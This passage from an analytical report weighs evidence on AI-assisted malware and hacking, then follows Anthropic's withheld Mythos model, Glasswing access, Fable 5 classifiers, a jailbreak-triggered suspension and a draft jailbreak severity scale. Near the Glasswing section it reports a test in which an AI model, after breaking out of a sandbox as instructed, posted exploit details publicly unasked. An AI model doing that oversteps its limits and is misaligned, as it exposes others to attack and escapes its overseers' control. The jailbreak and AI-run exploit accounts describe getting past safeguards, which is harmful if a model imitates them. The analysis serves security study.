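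A test that measures only attack also leaves out whatever defenders gain from AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object more broadly, in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, that measuring what a model can do isn't enough without also considering whether attackers will adopt it and how much harm they could then do. RAND's rerun removes much of the doubt about ability, at least against unpatched and unmonitored machines. It doesn't show how many novices want to attack someone, or whether they would know what to do with a victim's files.

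Trials with people also take a long time. RAND tested models from August 2025 or earlier and published its results the following May, when Opus 4.6 was already three months old. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found difficulties at every stage. One solution they describe is to create standard sets of tasks that researchers can reuse. RAND's rerun shows the benefit of reusing tasks, since it updated the results with AI agents for less than $20 in model costs. But without a new trial, nobody can be sure how much of an agent's ability beginners could use.

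The RAND studies also tested intrusion much more than malware writing. An agent that can write and run scripts to break into a system could presumably also write simple malware. But capturing a flag shows only that an attacker got in once, not whether a program left behind would survive on the victim's computer.

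## AI-written malware found in use

RAND's studies show what people and agents can do against prepared targets, but not whether criminals write malware with AI or whether that malware works. Most of the evidence on those two questions comes from companies that sell AI models or protection against attacks. An AI company can see what people ask its model to do, but seldom what they do with the answers. A security company can examine the malware that reaches its customers, but usually has to guess how someone wrote it.

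These companies also have products to promote. A security company gains customers when a threat looks frightening or when its products appear to stop it. An AI company wants to show that it catches people who misuse its models. Their counts are generally more trustworthy than the conclusions they draw, though each company chose what to count.

### What banned users wanted from Claude

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the activity on each account to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. People had used Claude to develop malware on 560 accounts (67%), but for lateral movement inside a victim's network on only 54 (6.5%). Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack, and either did the later work without Claude or never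 got that far.

"Malware development" is a broad category here. The examples include software that runs many online accounts automatically, which sounds closer to spam or fraud than to ransomware.

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and Guru and colleagues then picked those with enough detail to analyse. The sample therefore leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, anyone it banned after a brief exchange, and everyone who used another company's model. It may also exaggerate the share of malware writers, because a request for ransomware is more obviously suspicious than a question about moving between machines on a network, which could come from the network's administrator.

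Guru and colleagues gave each account in the review a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same review. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do the later, harder parts of an attack for people who lack the skill.

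The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the score measures how worrying an account looks. Someone who wrote working malware and never used it could score highly, and a beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, and it could explain the whole rise. If the riskier users had become about two and a half times as likely to be caught, relative to the others, their share would have gone from 33% to 56% without any change in how people used Claude. Requests to build malware and other tools fell by 12%, while requests to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. This may reflect a move towards live attacks, but better detection of such attacks would produce the same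 pattern.

About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, the agent that solved RAND's challenges. Their risk scores were no higher than those of people who only used the chatbot. This may not conflict with RAND's finding that agents do much better than novices with chatbots, because RAND measured success, which the risk score doesn't.

Anthropic gave the maximum risk score of 100 to a state-sponsored espionage operation that it disrupted in November 2025. The group behind it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but it had Claude Code carry out most of the attack and stepped in only at a few key moments. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group was skilled enough to design the software that let Claude work this way.

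### Files with traces of AI

Arctic Wolf, a security company, searched several malware collections for files with signs of AI involvement and found 22,331 between February 2025 and February 2026. Some of its detection rules matched traces that chatbots tend to leave in code, such as emoji, comments that read like a tutorial, and leftover references from a web search. Others flagged programs that contact an AI model while they run.

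These rules can flag human-written code and miss AI-written code. One rule, for emoji in one kind of Windows script, produced 30% of the matches, but people also put emoji in scripts. An attacker can escape most of the rules by tidying up the code before using it.

Arctic Wolf concluded that AI had expanded the range of people who can make malware. It could link only about 310 of the files (1.4%) to known groups and attributed the rest to "unknown or lower-skill actors", though an unknown author may be highly skilled.

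The better evidence comes from 92 files that Arctic Wolf's analysts read by hand. Some were polished programs for stealing passwords, including one family that its makers sold commercially and had improved over six generations. Others couldn't run because the code relied on components that didn't exist. One program that spread by itself and mined cryptocurrency was called a "rootkit", which is malware that hides deep inside a system, but bugs kept it from hiding. Inexperienced people were evidently trying to make malware with AI, and some were getting usable results. But the analysts chose these files for variety, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of AI-written malware works.

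Traditional antivirus programs, which look for known patterns, flagged nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company takes this as a sign that the malware was new or designed to avoid detection. That is probably true of some of the files, but antivirus programs are also unlikely to flag a script that is broken or harmless.

### The few samples that reached customers

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied how much of this malware reaches victims. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), it collected 405 samples from the company's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. It included anything connected with AI, even cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. Unit 42 found that 12 of the samples, or 3%, had appeared on customers' working computers.

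Most of the other 97% had never been part of a real attack. Researchers had written many of them to demonstrate a technique, and some were set up to attack only the computer they ran on. Companies had uploaded others to test their own defences. The rest were ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as a disguise.

Not all of the 12 were written with AI. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 included another only because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait. The 3% is a share of files, not of attacks, and the most widespread of the 12, a fake recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations.

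The figure has other limits. Although Unit 42 published it in August 2026, the data from customers' computers covers only December 2024 to June 2025, before the agents that did so well in RAND's rerun. The researchers also searched only for exact copies of the 405 files, so a version with a single character changed wouldn't have counted, and AI makes new versions easy to produce. Unit 42 also didn't report how many of 405 ordinary malware samples would have reached its customers, and that number might be small too.

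Palo Alto says its products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim doesn't cover computers without its products. Unit 42 also argues more generally that AI changes how people write malware, while most modern security software monitors what a program does once it starts. For example, ransomware still has to encrypt files, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This argument doesn't depend on how good Palo Alto's products are.

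### Why the numbers are compatible

Anthropic's 67% and Unit 42's 3% are shares of different things, so comparing them doesn't show how common AI-written malware is. Anthropic's figure is the share of people it caught who had wanted help with malware, while Unit 42's is the share of known samples that had reached one company's customers. Arctic Wolf's 22,331 is a count, which the company doesn't compare with the number of files it searched.

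Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for malware, and half of them each end up with five versions of a program, for a total of 2,500 files. If 3% of those files reach a real computer, that is 75 files, and security software stops most of them. An AI company would see 1,000 people trying to make malware, and a malware collection would receive thousands of files, but very few victims would suffer any damage.

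Unit 42's collection included many researchers' demonstrations, and Arctic Wolf's may have contained more or fewer of them. The 3% therefore doesn't show that about 660 of Arctic Wolf's files reached victims.

A better way to learn how much AI contributes to actual harm is to start with attacks and work backwards. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* comes closest to this. The company reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its analysts had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 25 were false alarms set off by programmers' ordinary AI tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. The other 34 were genuine, and Sophos added four more from other investigations.

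In 35 of the 38 cases, the attackers exploited the popularity of AI products. Most of these cases involved fake AI software, and 26 used Claude's name. Victims who thought they were installing an AI assistant installed malware instead. Only a handful of attackers used AI as a tool, always with a person in charge, and Sophos confirmed no case in which AI ran the attack.

Sophos could still have missed a lot of AI-written code, because analysts would tag a case only if something about it suggested AI. The finding is still credible, partly because a company that sells protection had little to gain from reporting so few of the more frightening attacks. It also agrees with Unit 42's result and with the objection that writing code was often not the bottleneck for attackers.

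### Beginners who got further with AI

The clearest case of a novice making malware with AI comes from Anthropic (2025), which reported in August that someone in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it on criminal forums. Prices ranged from $400 to $1,200, depending on what the buyer wanted. The seller had been active since at least January and appeared unable to write or fix the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic closed the seller's account.

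If Anthropic judged the seller's ability correctly, AI helped a novice start. Anthropic could follow the seller's requests over time, which are better evidence of ability than a finished program. But people often ask a model to do work they could do themselves, so their requests can make them look less capable than they are.

It is less clear whether the ransomware worked. Anthropic called it capable and described features meant to defeat security software, but named no buyers or victims. Criminals advertise products that don't work. Hughes and colleagues also found no credible sign on the forums that AI was making malware harder to detect.

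The seller was a beginner at programming but knew where to advertise, how to price several versions and how to stay anonymous. A novice without that knowledge would have had no customers for the same ransomware. The NCSC had expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools to unskilled ones, but here the supplier was an unskilled programmer. One such seller could supply ransomware to many people who had never used an AI model, although they could already buy it from others.

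FunkSec is better evidence that a beginner's malware can reach victims. Researchers at the security company Check Point regard its makers as inexperienced, and Unit 42 found seven versions on real computers, all produced between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from AI, but the pace alone is weak evidence, since a programmer can make seven slightly different versions of one program in an afternoon. Palo Alto's software recognised all seven versions as malware.

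Sophos describes another attack in which AI may have written faulty malware. The intruder broke in competently, but the ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. One command used in the attack had the uniform structure and step-by-step comments typical of a language model, though Sophos considers the evidence of AI circumstantial. If AI did write the ransomware, the attacker either couldn't judge the program or didn't check it.

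### VoidLink and the skilled developer

VoidLink, a set of programs for secretly controlling Linux servers, was so well made that Check Point's researchers at first thought a team had built it. But files that the developer accidentally exposed indicated that one person had probably directed the project and that a commercial AI coding tool had written nearly all of the code (Check Point Research, *VoidLink*, 2026). Development seems to have begun in late November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

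In this case, the coding tool helped an expert work faster. The developer knew what such a system needed, planned it carefully and tested the results. A beginner with the same tool would not have known what to ask for.

It is hard to say how much AI sped up the work. Check Point contrasts the roughly 30 weeks of work for three teams in the project's plans with the one week the developer seems to have needed. But AI wrote those plans, including the division into teams, and nobody knows whether 30 weeks was a sensible estimate. The developer also gave the AI some existing code to start from.

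Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found victims of VoidLink going back to September 2025, two months before the project supposedly began. Talos believes that these attacks used version 1.0 and that the exposed files describe version 2.0. If so, the developer spent the week rebuilding an existing program. Talos refers to a development time of about two months, which would make the work a little over three times as fast as planned, rather than 30 times. It still thinks that a small team would have struggled to do this without AI.

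According to Talos, the attackers who used VoidLink got into servers with passwords they already had or through known kinds of flaw, and showed no sign of using AI tools during the break-ins. Most of the victims were technology companies. Talos couldn't rule out that some of the activity was an authorised security exercise, because VoidLink keeps the kind of records that a legitimate testing company would need. The case is therefore stronger evidence of how quickly someone can build malware than of harm to victims.

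VoidLink also suggests that the larger counts over-represent beginners. Arctic Wolf's rules catch people who leave a chatbot's comments in their code, which a careful developer would remove. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because of the developer's mistake, and asks how many similar projects have gone unnoticed.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that most people on criminal forums asked models for malware as if typing into a search engine, and got unsophisticated results. More capable developers rarely discussed their work openly.

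The digest also found that criminals wanted to run open models on their own machines, where no company could ban them, but were disappointed by the results. One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Most of the criminals were still better off with commercial models, despite their restrictions. That was in early 2026, before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 made open models much better at hacking.

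Sophos found a smaller example, in which an attacker had used Claude to build a program for controlling other people's computers. The project's public history showed the attacker and Claude making changes over several days. The attacker broke into a financial company through a flaw in one of its web applications, then used the program there. The program ran on a machine that Sophos wasn't monitoring, but Sophos's software detected the attacker's activity on machines it did monitor. The program worked, though it isn't clear how much of it the attacker could have written alone.

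### A crude script in a real break-in

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an attacker who was neither an obvious beginner nor an expert. On 3 June 2026, the attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials. Within minutes, they ran a script that listed the network's users and computers, and about half an hour later they brought in a file-transfer tool that data thieves often use.

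Huntress, a security company, recovered the script and concluded that AI had written it. The title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the script ran. The attacker had also left in an example server name that the chatbot had apparently made up. The script also produced a neatly formatted report of what it found, which would be of little use to an attacker.

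The script worked, but criminals already had well-known tools for mapping a network, and this attacker used one later in the same break-in. AI may have saved the time needed to find or learn another tool. Antivirus programs had no record of the new script, which gave the attacker an advantage, but its activity was conspicuous enough for software that monitors behaviour to detect.

This incident is weak support for Huntress's claim that AI lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime. The attacker needed stolen credentials to get in and run the script, and the rest of the attack followed a routine that criminals had used for years. Huntress itself says that "AI isn't changing the game" here.

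### What Google has seen

Google sees how people misuse its Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins. Google's series of reports on attackers' use of AI has become steadily more alarmed in tone.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI during attacks, including tools that changed their behaviour as they ran. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focused again on productivity, describing gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, but that phrase is an impression and doesn't measure how many attacks AI made possible.

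Google's May report also described criminals who had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the flaw was in a popular tool for managing computer systems and let attackers get around two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once.

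The attack seems to have failed. SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it, and the software's maker has since fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. Both explanations could be true. Zero-days used to be available mainly to states and rich criminals, so AI may have given this group an exploit it couldn't otherwise have had, though the group still wasn't competent enough to use it.

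Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, describes Google's September report on how criminals and state groups were using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* gives a calmer account of the same findings, in which attackers mainly saved time on tasks that once took repeated research and coding. Those time savings are closer to the VoidLink case than to that of the ransomware seller.

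The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in November, described attackers moving from simple prompts to systems in which several agents work together. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system wrote and launched exploits without human input. The flaws it exploited already had fixes, so it threatened only people who hadn't installed them. Sophos had confirmed no attack run by AI in its cases up to June. The two findings are compatible because Google looked at more attackers and at a later period.

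### Whether attacks or losses have risen

Arctic Wolf's monthly counts of files with AI traces don't show the steady growth one might expect if AI were helping many more people to make malware. They rose from 1,441 in March 2025 to a peak of 2,454 in August, then fell to 1,321 in February 2026. Arctic Wolf warns that the counts are incomplete. Newer models may also leave fewer of the traces its rules detect, which could hide a real increase.

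Arctic Wolf's count rose from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which the company attributes to the release of DeepSeek-R1. More than half of the files in a subset its analysts reviewed had names starting with "deepseek", so attackers were using DeepSeek's models. But the counts begin in February, after R1's release on 20 January, and without earlier figures nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to R1.

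Broader measures don't clearly show AI's effect either. Cisco Talos summed up its casework for the last quarter of 2025 as "Less ransomware, same problems". Those cases come only from Talos's clients over three months, and ransomware can decline for reasons unrelated to AI, such as arrests or victims refusing to pay.

Prices on criminal markets suggest that criminals do find AI useful. The National CIO Review reports that stolen AI accounts more than doubled in price in 2026 amid growing demand. However, AI companies were also closing accounts and blocking misuse, and a shortage of working accounts would raise prices too. Buyers may also want stolen accounts for fraud or to avoid paying for an expensive model, rather than to write malware.

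There is no full-year total for losses in 2026 yet, and such a total couldn't separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects crime. To measure AI's contribution, investigators would need to take a random sample of break-ins each year, find out how the attackers wrote their tools, and compare the losses. The VoidLink case suggests that investigators would often be unable to tell how the tools were written.

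Security companies disagree about how urgent the problem is. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's director of threat intelligence, said in an interview the company published in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks hadn't yet reached the point where organisations needed to redesign their defences, though he saw early signs of attackers adopting AI. Sophos warns that attackers are using AI less than they could, and expects them to catch up. The counts from Anthropic, Arctic Wolf, Unit 42 and Sophos all end by June 2026, two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

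## Claude Mythos and Fable: withheld, released with limits, withdrawn and restored

The people in Anthropic's review of banned accounts had used versions of Claude that anyone could pay for. On 24 February 2026, the company's own staff began using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use an early version widely, a precaution it had never taken before. Over the following weeks, testers found that Mythos Preview could discover zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them without help.

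On 7 April Anthropic published the system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. It was the first time the company had done so without putting the model on general sale. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it was worried about misuse that nobody had yet seen. Anthropic already had a list of flaws in widely used software and knew that its model could exploit many of them.

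### A decision no rule required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says this policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Its assessment under the policy covers help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from these to be low. The assessment does not cover hacking by users.

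Anthropic therefore went further than its own rules required, but it could also have reversed the decision without breaking them. If its policy had included a capability threshold for hacking, a level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards, outsiders would have known in advance what would make Anthropic hold a model back. OpenAI's policy had such a threshold, the "High" level against which it tested gpt-oss.

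### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 capture-the-flag challenges from a public collection called Cybench. The model solved every challenge every time, which shows only that the challenges had become too easy. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws in real software, Anthropic reports that the model succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. That cuts the failure rate by about half, but it wouldn't obviously justify withholding a model.

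A test on the Firefox browser showed a much larger jump. Opus 4.6 had helped find flaws in version 147 but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed the flaws, Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of crashes that the flaws had caused and five attempts at each group. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws and built working exploits for them.

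Nearly all the model's successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts are weaker evidence than attempts on 250 separate flaws would have been. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still beat its predecessors. It used four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not consistently. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have had to get past it.

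In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. It failed on a test range that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The results suggested that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. But the company ran its own hacking tests with the model's extended thinking switched off, although in longer tasks the model could use a tool to work things out between steps. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from training rather than from a long chain of thought before each answer.

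Withholding a model does not remove the risks of using it inside the company. During a test, someone playing a user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to a researcher. Anthropic reports that the model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

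On the same day, Anthropic named 11 partners that would get the model through what it called Project Glasswing: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

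By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, according to Anthropic. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The makers had fixed both before the announcement. For many of the flaws that were still open, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would let the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Outsiders therefore could not check most of the thousands at first.

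The argument for Glasswing is that defenders should get the model first, because other developers will soon build models this good at hacking and some of those models will reach attackers. Attackers won't be able to use the flaws that defenders have fixed by then.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting a model only buys time, because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by distilling them. The releases that followed Mythos support this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in April, and by June Mondaq was citing a version of it, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alongside Mythos as a reason for new government action. On 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws.

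Anthropic had expected other models to catch up, so the objection really concerns what defenders could do in 143 days. A head start of T days protects the owner of a computer only if

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < T

If the first two take 90 days, owners have 53 days left. Mosk's study suggests that the large technology firms with early access used the first part of the period well, yet attackers exploited as many flaws as before. Slow installation of fixes may explain this. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than organisations could patch them.

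People who are slow to install fixes may also be in more danger than before. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw at the core of Windows in 31 minutes. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, and writing an exploit used to take experts a lot of time. If it becomes much faster, that share could rise.

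According to Just Security, at least one group also got into Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic could cut off such access because the weights had not leaked, but the risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

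Most critics nevertheless wanted wider access. Nearly all the first partners were American. European governments asked why a private US company was making decisions that affected their security, and poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities were left out of the programme. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The White House reportedly resisted an early plan to add 70 more organisations.

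A hospital outside Glasswing still gets some protection from it, since the hospital probably runs software made by Microsoft or based on Linux. It gets none for old systems whose makers no longer issue fixes, or for programs that nobody in the project has examined. Choosing the makers of the most widely used software was a sensible way to protect many people at once, but it did the least for those who were already worst defended.

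On 2 June Anthropic offered Mythos access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic would not name them, but they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

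Any such programme had to exclude some people, because giving the model to everyone would have meant giving it to attackers. The stronger complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic could hold the company to account for its choices. Anthropic seemed to accept part of this complaint in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 users get the full model's answers on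 hacking.

This arrangement let the public use the model for other work before it was safe in every respect. It also made the safety of the release depend heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who fully bypassed them would have something close to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests with the classifiers on, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

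A thousand hours of searching without success gives only limited reassurance. If researchers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in that time is still compatible with one every 330 hours or so, and attackers around the world could put in 330 hours of work in a day. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people before they did much harm, so it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

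### The safety margin and who pays for it

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately makes its classifiers strict enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as dangerous ones. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin". Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Claude model.

The margin is there to catch dangerous requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. It also means that someone who gets a little way past the classifier mostly reaches harmless material.

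Simple arithmetic shows why a developer might accept many mistakes of this kind. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, h the cost of answering a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking is the better choice when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which happens when

p > c / (c + h)

If answering a harmful request does 99 times as much harm as blocking an honest one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A mistaken block is less annoying when the request is passed to Opus 4.8 instead of refused. If that halved the harm of a mistaken block, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%, so having a decent substitute justifies blocking more requests.

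Nearly all the people the classifiers interrupt are honest users. Anthropic reported at the launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the figure were exactly 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious. Of 100,000 sessions, the classifiers would interrupt 5,000, and even if they caught all 100 malicious ones, 98% of the interrupted sessions would be honest. The reported figure is also an average across users, so someone who repairs software flaws for a living might trigger the classifiers every day, while a novelist might never notice them.

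After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers are supposed to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware; avoiding antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; penetration testing; finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
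| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Writing secure code; fixing known flaws; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Developing malware is in the strictest category because Anthropic thinks help with it does much more for attackers than for defenders. Studying malware is in the most lenient category, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because an analyst who wants to know what a suspicious file does may have to paste in the same code as a criminal who wants to improve it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, warned in October that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the company's public models.

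### Withdrawn after three days

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law. It forbade access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

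Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. With those safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the order gave no details of the government's concern. The company argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

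Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticised the order because it followed no formal tests or agreed limit on what makes a model too dangerous, and because it came after customers had started relying on the model. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Transformer pointed out that this dispute made it hard to know whether the order was about safety at all.

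The government had some reason to act quickly, though. If the bypass had exposed the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, attackers could have done a lot of damage during the several weeks a full investigation would have taken. Whether the order was justified therefore depends mainly on what the bypass let attackers do that they couldn't do already.

### What weaker models could do

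Anthropic tested this by giving the same work to other models. It reported that "many less capable models", including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also tried the exploit demonstration with eight models, and all of them produced the same result, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If anyone with Haiku could already get this demonstration, Fable 5 gave an attacker almost no extra help.

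This comparison follows the reasoning about marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, because it tests a specific act against a specific baseline. Naming the models makes it more convincing than a general statement that "other models can do this too". One of them is from Moonshot, which has published the weights of other Kimi models, so the comparison does not rest entirely on services that their owners can monitor and shut down.

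Anthropic gave no success rates for the comparison, so a reader can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 managed the demonstration on the first attempt or after many. The test also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The government was presumably worried about what a more determined person might have gotten from Fable 5 in the same way, which the test can't show. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and only reached into the safety margin.

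Anthropic made this judgement about its own product while it was losing sales every day. It says it reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Testing the safeguards is different from repeating the comparison between models. Amazon's involvement carries some weight because it had found the bypass, but it is also a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

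The government eased its restrictions only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

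Under the settlement, the new classifier has a wider safety margin and stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes. If Anthropic's comparison was right, users were losing some useful help to block something that eight other models would still do.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

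Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic has since begun drafting one. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
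3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn of the technique.

In the fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent, much as the formula for expected harm does. If each extra point meant three times the danger, two extra points would mean nine times.

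A score of zero for capability gain is enough to end the process and put the jailbreak at level 0. Based on Anthropic's own account of the June incident, the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal for all users would have scored at or near the bottom of the scale. Reviewers can raise a level if they think the formula has missed something, but they can't lower it. This helps guard against wishful thinking, though it does little if the developer alone decides the first score.

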